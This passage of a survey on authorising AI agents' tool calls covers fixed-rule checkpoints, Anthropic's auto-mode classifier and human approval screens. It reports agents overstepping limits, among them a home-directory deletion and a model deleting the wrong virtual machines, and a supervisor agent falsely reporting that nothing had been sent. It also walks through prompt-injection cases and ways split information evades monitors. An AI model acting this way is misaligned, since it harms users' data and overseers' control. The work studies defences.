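An agent can still complete its task after a rule blocks one of its actions. FORGE gives the agent a reason for each refusal, and in the airline test many agents used it to correct their mistakes. Among the 33 combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked something, the success rate rose by 31 percentage points. On AgentDojo, however, the rules also stopped many actions that users wanted. The median check took less than one millisecond in the customer-service tests.

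Someone also has to write the rules. FORGE can use a language model to translate written requirements into Datalog, but the translation isn't guaranteed to be correct and needs checking. In FORGE, the operator sets the policy before the agents start work, whereas systems like the one in *MasDrift* (2026) compile rules from the user's request.

### Framework, gateway, operating system or receiving service

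The same rule can run in several places, which differ in what it can read and how an action might avoid it.

| Place | What the rule can read | How an action could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The tool, its arguments and the messages that led to the call | A script or connection that the framework does not monitor |
| Tool gateway | The tool, its arguments and the identity of the caller | A direct connection to a tool that accepts the agent's credentials |
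| Operating-system boundary | Files and network requests from any program the agent runs | A channel that the monitor does not control |
| Receiving service | The final request, the account and the credential | Only through a different service, since this one carries out the request itself |

A check in the framework has the most information about what led to a call. FORGE runs there, so it can connect a payment to a message that passed through three agents. But it covers only the frameworks and web libraries its developers have attached it to. If an agent's code opens a raw network connection, FORGE does not detect it.

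AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, guidance for customers of Amazon's cloud service, recommends putting a fixed check in a gateway, a separate service through which agents reach their tools. The gateway keeps the credentials for the tools and refuses every call that no policy permits. Its rules can use the call's arguments and the user's role, for example to let clinicians reschedule appointments only for their own patients. The gateway doesn't have the history behind a call unless somebody sends it. For the invoice rule, an approval record that the gateway can look up would be enough.

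Shaw tested how the cases a rule can cover depend on where it runs. He ran one policy in a wrapper inside the agent's program, at a gateway, at a network proxy and in the coding agent's hook. Apart from the defect with large numbers, the policy produced the same decision wherever it could handle a case. But the proxy could not handle 367 of the 1,540 cases. The gateway and the hook each missed almost 1,200, mostly because of how the tests were set up. Without those, the gateway missed 317 and the hook 331. The median delay was 40 milliseconds for the wrapper and 92 for the gateway, both negligible for a payment.

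At the operating-system boundary, coverage no longer depends on the agent's software. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) places the agent and its tools inside a small virtual machine and monitors everything that leaves it. The paper distinguishes confinement from authorisation. Confinement means that nothing gets out unless the monitor releases it, and it holds even if the agent is entirely hostile. Authorisation means that the monitor releases the right things, which the paper measures but does not guarantee.

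Authorisation is harder at this boundary because the monitor receives file operations and web requests but not tool names. Kairos decrypts web traffic, so it can find an account number in a request to the bank. But it would need a rule for that bank's format to recognise the request as a payment.

Kairos has three possible verdicts instead of two. It releases an action if the values that determine what it does, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source and any sensitive data is allowed to go to that destination. It refuses whatever an explicit rule forbids. It defers everything else to a "decision oracle", which may be a person or a language model. Where possible, Kairos holds the deferred action while the agent carries on with a provisional result. Suppose a set-up guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the user saves a version of the code, as many honest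 guides do. Kairos can hold the script back, let it run inside the virtual machine and discard it if it tries to send out a password.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks. Hempel and colleagues then tested the fixed policy alone by refusing every action that it deferred to the oracle. Attacks succeeded about as rarely as with the oracle, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. The policy therefore provided the protection, and the oracle let the agent complete more harmless tasks by approving actions that the policy could not.

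These figures come from a simulation that gave the monitor more information than a real boundary would. AgentDojo's tools exist only inside the benchmark's program, so Hempel and colleagues gave the monitor the name and arguments of each tool call directly. They measured a delay of about two milliseconds per file operation and one per web request on a real virtual machine, but they did not measure how well the policy works when the monitor has only files and requests.

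The receiving service, such as the bank, is the hardest checkpoint to bypass, but it has the least information about what the user told the agents. AWS recommends passing the user's identity with each call so that the service can apply the user's limits instead of the agent's. *Bounded Agents* likewise treats its gateway as an addition to the service's own checks. But a user's limits don't show whether the user has approved today's batch, so the bank would have to ask the user or receive proof of the approval.

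### Identical inputs and divided information

A fixed rule can't distinguish a wanted action from an unwanted one if its inputs are the same for both, wherever it runs. Suppose a check reads only the payment order and the vendor list. It receives 100 identical orders to pay Acme 4,200 pounds, and the user wanted 95 of them. The check can allow all 100, including the five unwanted ones, or block all 100. A more complex rule with the same inputs has the same limit. To separate the two groups, the check needs an input that differs between them, such as a record of the user's approval.

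Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, make this argument and use it to criticise tests that count only blocked attacks. A check that refuses everything would get a perfect score. They instead pair a prohibited use of some data with a use that the task requires, and count a success only if the system gets both right:

C = (1 − D) × A.

D is 1 if the prohibited use goes ahead, A is 1 if the required use goes ahead, and each is 0 otherwise. A check that blocks everything has D = 0 and A = 0, so it scores zero.

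In one test, each scenario contained two records of the same type, one that the agents had to share and one that they had to withhold. A check that recognised only the type of data never got both right, because both records looked sensitive. Linking each permission to a specific record, and enforcing it with ordinary code, raised the success rate to about 99%. A rule for "vendor payments" has the same problem as the check on data types, since payments on approved and unapproved invoices are both vendor payments.

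Several agents can also divide information so that no single message contains anything prohibited. If one agent sends "12" and another sends "34", a third can put together the access code 1234. Zhang and colleagues split protected records among messages, stored notes and handoffs so that no piece was recognisable by itself. They then gave the same proposed actions to two versions of a check, one that examined each piece separately and one that examined all the pieces together.

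| What the check examined | Prohibited actions carried out | Authorised actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Each piece separately | 413 of 480 | 459 of 480 |
| All pieces together | 0 of 480 | 459 of 480 |

The check on separate pieces failed so often partly because it allowed actions when it could not identify the record. Refusing those actions by default would have stopped the prohibited ones, but also the authorised ones, which gave the check the same inputs. The experiment therefore illustrates that a fixed rule cannot distinguish between actions when its inputs are identical, as well as the danger of dividing information.

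Because the researchers constructed these cases, the numbers do not measure how often the problem occurs in practice. When models wrote the intermediate messages themselves, the final agent reassembled a prohibited record in only three of 60 pairs, and the check on the combined pieces stopped all three. That check can become harder when more agents hold a piece of the record, although adding agents without a piece made no difference. With 16 agents, 15 of which held a piece, the check failed to connect the pieces in 19 of 168 runs, even though all the pieces were available.

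If compromised agents split a false invoice into several small payments, a limit on each payment lets them all through, but a limit on the total for each vendor can stop them.

### Biased decisions and dishonest tools

A rule that uses all the right facts about a call can still miss a problem that occurs before or after the call. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare an agent to a compiler, which has to preserve a program's meaning when translating it into machine code. They argue that an agent carries out its user's intent faithfully only if four properties all hold. The table shows what a fixed rule at the tool call can do for each property.

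| Property | Requirement | Effect of a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action goes back to an instruction from the authenticated user. | Can enforce this if it has a reliable record of the instructions. |
| Data flow integrity | Data goes only to permitted destinations. | Can enforce this for data whose origin it can trace. |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant planted text does not change the agent's decisions. | Has no effect if the resulting call is permitted. |
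| Tool integrity | A tool does only what it declares. | Has no effect once the tool has received the call. |

Qu and colleagues define judgment integrity by the equation

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

J is the agent's decision, q is the user's request, and d is the outside material the agent has to read. The symbol δ is planted text that should not affect the right answer, and ⊕ means adding that text to the material. The decision should be the same with or without the planted text.

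For example, a user might ask the agents to compare quotes from three verified suppliers and pay a deposit to the best one. One quote includes the sentence "Industry experts consider us the most reliable supplier in the country", and the agents choose that supplier because of it. The rule allows the payment because the account is on the list, the amount is below the limit and the user asked for a deposit to be paid. Requiring the user to approve the exact order helps only if they notice that the comparison was unfair.

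Qu and colleagues consider this the least developed of the four areas, because an agent cannot compare quotes without reading them. Their equation also covers only the effect of planted text, so an agent that misreads every quote in the same way satisfies the equation and still picks the wrong supplier.

Tool integrity fails when a tool carries out the approved call and then does something else. A malicious payment tool could pay Acme the 4,200 pounds and also send the bank password to a stranger. The rule would still allow the call, because it checks the call and not the tool's code. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign that placed more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in the public collection for OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. None of the 11 defences they review covers all four properties, and those that focus on tool calls generally assume that the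 tools can be trusted.

A monitor like Kairos can stop the password theft if the tool runs inside the virtual machine, because the extra connection has to cross the machine's boundary. Restricting the tool's connections helps less when the tool misuses one it needs. A payment tool must be able to reach the bank, and a malicious payment tool can replace Acme's account number in the order after the rule has approved it.

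## Can a model or a person judge at the tool call what the user meant?

A fixed rule works only if someone has written down in advance what the user allows, and for many requests nobody has. "Clean up my branches" may or may not include branches on a shared server. A rule against deleting shared branches would protect most users but obstruct one who wanted them deleted. In the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that did more than asked while staying within their permissions.

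When an agent proposes to delete a branch, a language model or a person can judge whether the user's words cover that deletion. Either can examine the call itself, which is better evidence than the summaries many reviewing agents read.

### How auto mode handles a tool call

Claude Code's manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. It introduced auto mode as an alternative, in which a second model, the classifier, decides whether to allow an action instead of asking the user.

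Many calls never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation, the software sorts calls in this order:

1. It applies any rules that the user or organisation has set. In auto mode, it ignores rules broad enough to allow any code to run, such as permission for every Python command, because they would bypass the classifier.
2. It allows actions that only read data and edits to files in the working folder, with a few exceptions for protected files.
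3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, calls to outside tools and requests to start a subagent.

The classifier has two stages. The first gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the call, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is yes, the second stage rereads the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Because the second stage reviews only calls the first has flagged, it reduces false alarms but may release some dangerous calls.

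The classifier is instructed to judge what a call would really do and to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" therefore doesn't authorise deleting a batch of branches the agent selected. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

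A user can clear many blocks by replying, but must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a branch) is not enough, because it doesn't specify the branch. The approval covers only one action unless the user says it should continue to apply.

### Why the classifier does not read everything

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could argue that "the user implicitly approved it earlier", and the tool results because planted instructions arrive in them. In the invoice chain, such a classifier would not read the false statement that the account holder has approved payment.

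Anthropic also found that adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. When shown only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because it had no evidence of what they wanted.

The classifier doesn't see tool results, so if an agent asks to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps with facts its own software collects. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier.

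### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic's first results, from March 2026, show the trade-off between the two stages.

| Test set | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

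The 17% is the most relevant figure for intent, because in these cases a real agent went beyond what its user had authorised. It is also the least certain, since with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes) has not asked for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct this but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

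By August 2026, Anthropic had strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. This figure includes attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic, but the classifier also improved on a set that Anthropic never had. On that set, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

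Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode, so this test shows little about what the classifier adds. The August results don't include a new miss rate for real overeager actions.

### Requests that leave out their own limits

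*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study with vaguer requests, found much higher miss rates. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 software operations tasks with a clear goal but unclear limits. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the limits in the researchers' answer key. More than a third of actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent edited files in the project folder instead of running a command. The classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did judge and blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it judged. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the deliberately ambiguous tasks and do not consider the two results contradictory.

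*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to investigate why automatic approvers fail. Claude Code's approver allowed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's allowed 78 of 84, and the one in Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, allowed 28 of 35. The verdicts were also unstable. When Claude Code's approver judged the same 24 actions twice more, it allowed 10 the first time and 16 the second.

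In one task, a user asked the system to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. The approvers could have blocked these actions as unclear, but they couldn't have known that the user prohibited them.

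Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the approvers judge the same actions again.

| Approver | Out-of-scope actions allowed: original request | Out-of-scope actions allowed: limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Authorised actions blocked: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
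| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so missing evidence of intent caused much of the apparent bad judgement. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But the sentences stating the limits came from the answer key, and a real user might forget a limit or state it wrongly.

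Using a stronger model did not have the same effect. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions with the stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the second-stage requests and the software treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also blocked far more authorised actions.

Tool results helped approvers once the limits were clear. In a version of the test that used the same procedure for every model, approvers missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they had only the job's number, and 4% when they had the earlier tool results, which could show who owned the job. Anthropic gave up this benefit when it decided to remove tool results. However, Yang and colleagues put no planted instructions in the material the approvers read, so the test did not measure the risk that Anthropic wanted to avoid.

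Codex also wrongly allowed some actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised. It rates authorisation and risk separately, and in one run with the limits stated, it blocked all 46 poorly authorised actions that it rated high-risk but allowed 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. A payment approver that worked this way might release a small payment, because the loss would be modest, even though the user never approved it.

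### When a command does not show its effect

An approver may understand the request and still not know what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove temporary build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which follows instructions in a project file. In one project the command deletes only the build files, but in another the same command also deletes the source code.

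Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what it changes. A language model compares these changes with the user's request, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. They tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly damaged files, and on 102 copies in which the same tool was harmless. The model blocked 61.8% of the harmless copies when it couldn't see the recorded changes, and 1.0% when it could. When it could see them, it also stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks.

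Wu and colleagues also ran Claude Code's auto mode on the dangerous tasks, and 62.7% ended in harm. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier, the share fell to 6.9%. Both the agent and the classifier ran on models from companies other than Anthropic, so the 62.7% is not a measurement of auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

Nobody can try out a payment this way, because restoring a workspace does not bring the money back. But an order that contains the final account and amount already shows the payment's main effect.

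### Checks when agents hand over work

When one agent delegates to another, the orchestrator's message takes the place of the user's message inside the subagent, so the classifier can mistake it for the user's. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote. In the invoice chain, the classifier would find "pay nothing until I approve" and no later approval, so it should block the payment agent from starting. If it wrongly accepts the task, the later check on the payment itself may not correct the mistake.

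A subagent can also become compromised while working on a legitimate task. Claude Code checks each of the subagent's actions by the same rules as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier also reviews what the subagent did and, according to the current documentation, its final report.

This last review can only add a warning to the report. It can't undo what the subagent has already done, and the orchestrator may ignore the warning. If the classifier is unavailable, the report arrives with a note telling the orchestrator to verify the work. None of the figures Anthropic published in March or August measures either handoff check on its own, so they don't show how often either is right.

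### How well people judge individual requests

A person can also serve as the enforcement check if the software holds the call until they answer. The person who made the request knows what they meant, but that helps only if they read what they are approving. People who answer many approval prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of people and its classifier. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, but never ran the command.

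The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. The testers also added little as a second check, since they blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it published these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. Each tester received only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people. Anthropic did not say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions. The difference between 13.6%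 and 89% is still too large for these limitations to explain easily.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and a model graded the harm.

Outside this study, many users avoid the requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions without review. In 31, the user had received a request that showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

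Watching an agent work does not necessarily help a person judge its requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watch the agent's output and interrupt when necessary review its approval requests less closely. A long record of approvals is also poor evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that it may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish the work.

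People seem to engage more with a few substantial questions than with a long series of small ones. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests. This does not prove that people are better at noticing danger in a plan, since they may reject one because they want a different approach, and most individual requests are harmless. Even so, for the invoice chain, the difference favours a single request to approve the finished batch, when the accounts and amounts are known, over a request for every tool call.

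### What an approval should show

Even an attentive person can approve the wrong action if the screen omits relevant information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's condition.

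The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
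| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen showed the reviewer that the attachment came from the full invoice data and that approving would send it to the auditor, without indicating whether this was allowed. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the effect of approval was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

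Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions, although half of all the requests were unsafe. Unsafe requests would be much rarer at work, so people would probably be less alert.

The facts also have to come from a reliable source, because an agent that writes its own approval request can leave out whatever would make the user refuse. The automated approvers that Kodathala and colleagues tested missed a hidden recipient when they read the agent's description but caught it when they read the actual call. Hossain and colleagues take the facts from a record of the actual tool calls, never from the agent's own account.

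### Binding the approval to the action

After the user approves an action, the system must carry out that action and no other. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) studies cases in which a coding agent's software fails to ensure this, even without an attacker. For example, a subagent may rely on an approval that the user gave to another agent, or a new session may reuse an approval from an earlier session.

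Wang proposes tying each approval to seven things:

- the person who gave it
- the agent that may use it
- the session
- the tool
- the arguments
- the scope of the permission
- the time at which it expires

In replays of recorded runs, this check prevented approvals from passing to another agent or session, but it did not prevent actions with hidden side effects. In one test, the user had approved an exact command to save a set of changes, but a script in the project automatically added other changed files. In 9 of 20 runs, this saved a file the user had not meant to include. The check allowed it because all seven details still matched.

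*Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) describes the same problem with `npm run build`, a command that runs whatever build steps a project defines. The approved command can stay the same while a script it runs changes and starts downloading files. Approval therefore also needs to cover the scripts the command will run, or their effects.

### Approving the invoice batch

Suppose the payment agent asks the user to approve a batch it has assembled. If the agent writes the request itself, the user might see "12 routine vendor payments, reviewed and ready to send." The user can't tell from this whether the agent has changed an account number or added a payment.

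The software around the payment tool can build a better screen from the order it is holding and from records that no agent can change.

| What the user reads | Where the software gets it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The payee, account and amount of each payment, and the total | The order waiting at the payment tool | An unfamiliar payee or a wrong amount |
| A note beside any account that differs from the last payment to that vendor | The bank's payment history | An account number that an attacker has replaced |
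| The user's instruction to pay nothing before approval | The stored original message | A condition that an agent dropped from its summary |
| A statement that approval will send the money today | The settings of the payment tool | That the user is releasing the payments, not just approving a draft |

The false statement on the invoice does not appear on this screen, and a classifier that follows Anthropic's current rules should not accept it. Under those rules, a condition such as "wait until I review" stays in force until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the agent believes the condition has been met. But the classifier finds the condition by rereading the conversation, so the condition can be lost when the software shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

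Under the same rules, the reply "looks good" should not release the batch, because it names neither the payments nor their details. The user might only have meant that the layout was right. Pressing a button marked "Send 12 payments, 18,350 pounds" leaves much less room for misunderstanding.

The software should then make the approval valid only for that exact order, only once and only for a short time. These limits do not help if the invoice reader changed an account number before the user saw the batch, when only the note about the changed account can alert the user. A first payment to a vendor has no earlier account to compare, so the screen should show that nobody has confirmed the account.

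Listing the whole batch also makes it easier to notice an invoice that an attacker has split into several small payments. If the payments fall in different batches, the screen needs to show recent payments to the same vendor. A tired user might still approve the batch without reading it. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its study suggests they will review them better if the software has not already asked them to approve 50 harmless actions that day.

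## Should the check consult the original request or the authority passed down the chain?

Most tool calls never reach a person, so a check usually needs a stored record of what the user allowed. Even a check in the right place fails if that record is wrong, for example, when a guard beside the payment agent has only the orchestrator's instruction to "pay the batch".

To give the check better evidence, the system can turn the user's request into a policy at the start, store that policy outside the agents and compare every call with it. Alternatively, it can attach a policy to each handoff, so that each agent gets its authority from the agent before it and can pass on no more than it received. This restriction is called attenuation.

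*MasDrift* compares these designs on 600 office tasks. The tests include no attacker, so they show what happens to a user's limits when honest agents delegate work to one another. The paper calls the loss of those limits authorization drift.

### How often delegation breaks the user's limits

Each task requires some preparation and reserves certain actions for the user's later approval. In one task, which is almost the same as the invoice example, the user wants pending vendor payments checked against purchase orders and a batch prepared for approval. The agents have the tools for this work, but also tools that issue the payments, email the vendors and post to the ledger. Tasks average about four required steps and three reserved actions, and 99% of the reserved actions are irreversible.

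The researchers ran the tasks with nine arrangements of agents. In a peer network, any agent can hand work to any other. In a hierarchy, supervisors divide up the work and only the agents at the bottom carry it out. The table shows averages over five models, with no check on the agents' calls.

| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
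| Two peers | 0.8% | 87.0% |
| Four peers | 0.8% | 86.3% |
| Four peers with specialised roles | 0.6% | 85.7% |
| Eight peers | 0.6% | 85.7% |
| One level of supervisors, 3 agents | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two levels of supervisors, 7 agents | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Two levels with specialised roles | 12.6% | 97.9% |
| Three levels of supervisors, 15 agents | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Hierarchies completed more tasks than peer networks but also broke the user's limits more often, in 11.7% of tasks on average compared with 0.7%. Going from two levels to three raised the rate of unauthorised actions by eight percentage points, while the number of completed tasks hardly increased. The number of agents does not explain the difference, since eight peers did no worse than two.

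Depth may be only part of the cause, because deeper hierarchies also make many more tool calls. With GPT-5.4 Nano, calls per task rose about four and a half times from one level to three, and unauthorised calls rose by nearly the same factor. With Qwen3.7 Plus, calls rose about fivefold but unauthorised calls rose 26-fold, so the extra calls alone cannot explain that increase.

The agents' instructions differed too. The researchers told the single agent that it was responsible for staying within what the user had asked for. They told workers under a supervisor to stay within their assigned task, but also to complete it "end-to-end" and use every relevant tool. A hierarchy with more cautious instructions might do better.

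### Where the limit disappears

Another language model read the record of each run and judged whether the user's constraint was weaker or missing by the time it reached an agent that acted. Across all the multi-agent arrangements, 88% of the losses it located occurred at the first handoff. Even with three levels of supervisors, the figure was 72%. These losses occurred even though the supervisors' instructions required every task description to include a heading for the user's authorisation boundary.

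In one run, a user asked the system to prepare a child's immunisation record for a school and said a nurse had to review it before anything went out. The top supervisor passed this restriction to two team supervisors. One of them forwarded an empty message to its two workers, who could still tell what the job was but not that they had to wait. Both workers sent the record. The other team received the restriction, stopped at a draft and asked the user. The top supervisor then reported that nobody had sent anything to the school.

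Lost constraints do not explain all the violations, however. With Qwen3.7 Plus and three levels of supervisors, 33.5% of runs contained an unauthorised action, but the judging model found a lost constraint in only 1.3%. It had detected 83% of the losses that people identified in a test sample, so missed losses are unlikely to explain the gap. Many of these agents probably received the constraint and acted anyway. A check on their calls could have stopped them, but better handoff messages would not have.

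The team that mixed models had the worst results. It used GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano in every other role. The figures below are averages over the four hierarchies.

| Team | Runs in which the constraint was lost | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol throughout | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol leading GPT-5.4 Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano throughout | 1.7% | 9.4% |

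Sol often left the user's limit out of its task descriptions, but when Sol also carried out the tasks, it rarely took the reserved actions. Nano was much less restrained. The mixed team therefore did worse than either model alone, a result that an operator who had tested only Sol would not have expected. Sol's percentages and token totals fit about 200 tasks per arrangement, not 600, but the smaller sample can't explain the difference between 1.0% and 24.9%.

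### The Codex deletions of July 2026

*MasDrift* gives a real example of the same failure. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer reported that Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted most of the files in his home directory during a clean-up task. A reviewing subagent had reportedly misread `$HOME`, the variable that holds that directory's path, and run a command to delete everything in the directory.

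In a statement reproduced on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, wrote that such deletions most commonly occurred when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary directory and then deleted the real one by mistake. OpenAI's explanation does not involve a limit lost in delegation. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI said such deletions should not happen even without those protections and promised more safeguards.

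On this account, the subagent may have understood the user's limit and still made an error in a command. A policy that allowed deletions only in the project folder could have stopped the command, whether the policy came from the user's request or from a handoff. But the check would have had to examine the actual location, because the text `$HOME` doesn't show which directory the command will delete.

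OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case that shows more clearly what a policy derived from the original request adds. A user authorised the deletion of virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped their running processes and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

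OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and to the model's tendency to assume that it may do anything the user has not clearly prohibited. A policy that lists what the user allowed prohibits everything else. If it permits deleting only machines 1 to 3, it blocks deleting machine 5, even though nobody thought to prohibit that.

### How a request becomes a verdict

Both designs in *MasDrift* start with the same kind of policy. It contains one rule for every tool, and each rule has a scope, which describes the permitted use, and a stage, which indicates when the permission applies. These are some of the rules that the system wrote for the vendor-payment task, in simplified wording:

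| Tool | Scope | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve purchase orders | Orders for this week's pending bills | Allowed now |
| Draft a payment batch | Checked payments, for the user to review | Allowed now |
| Issue a vendor payment | Payments in the approved batch | After approval |
| Email a payment confirmation | Payments that the user approved and the system issued | After approval |
| Search the policy manual | Outside the task | Never |

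A language model separate from the working agents writes these rules. It reads only the user's request and the names and descriptions of the tools. If it omits a tool or writes an unusable rule for one, using that tool requires the user's confirmation.

When an agent proposes a call, the check gives it two scores:

- The scope score ρ is 0 if the arguments fit the scope, 1 if this is uncertain and 2 if they do not fit.
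- The stage score ζ is 0 for "allowed now", 1 for "after approval" and 2 for "never".

The higher score determines the verdict:

verdict = max(ρ, ζ).

A result of 0 allows the call, 1 requires the user's confirmation and 2 blocks it. Ordinary code looks up the stage and takes the maximum, but a language model judges the scope in all but the simplest cases. The check can therefore make mistakes that a fixed rule would not, although if the model fails, the check treats the scope as uncertain and asks the user to confirm.

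### The invoice batch under each design

Suppose the check uses the policy from the original request. The payment agent has read a false statement on an invoice that the account holder already approved the batch, and it proposes to pay. The payments fit the scope, so ρ = 0, but the rule requires approval, so ζ = 1 and the check asks the user. The statement has no effect because the system wrote the policy before any agent opened the invoice, and because the statement is not an approval from the user.

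If the payment agent proposes a payment outside the batch, ρ = 2 and the check blocks it. A changed account number inside the batch is harder to catch. The scope mentions payments in the batch but doesn't specify accounts, so the call might still appear to fit. The user could notice the change only if the confirmation shows the account.

In the passed-down design, the orchestrator starts with the same policy, and a language model narrows it at every handoff. This model reads the current policy, the delegated subtask, the receiving agent's role and the list of tools. It does not read the user's request. For each tool, it can propose an extra condition a on the scope s and a stricter stage ẑ. Ordinary code then builds the next rule:

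s′ = s and a

z′ = max(z, ẑ)

The code keeps every existing condition and discards any attempt to loosen a rule, so a compromised agent cannot widen its own authority.

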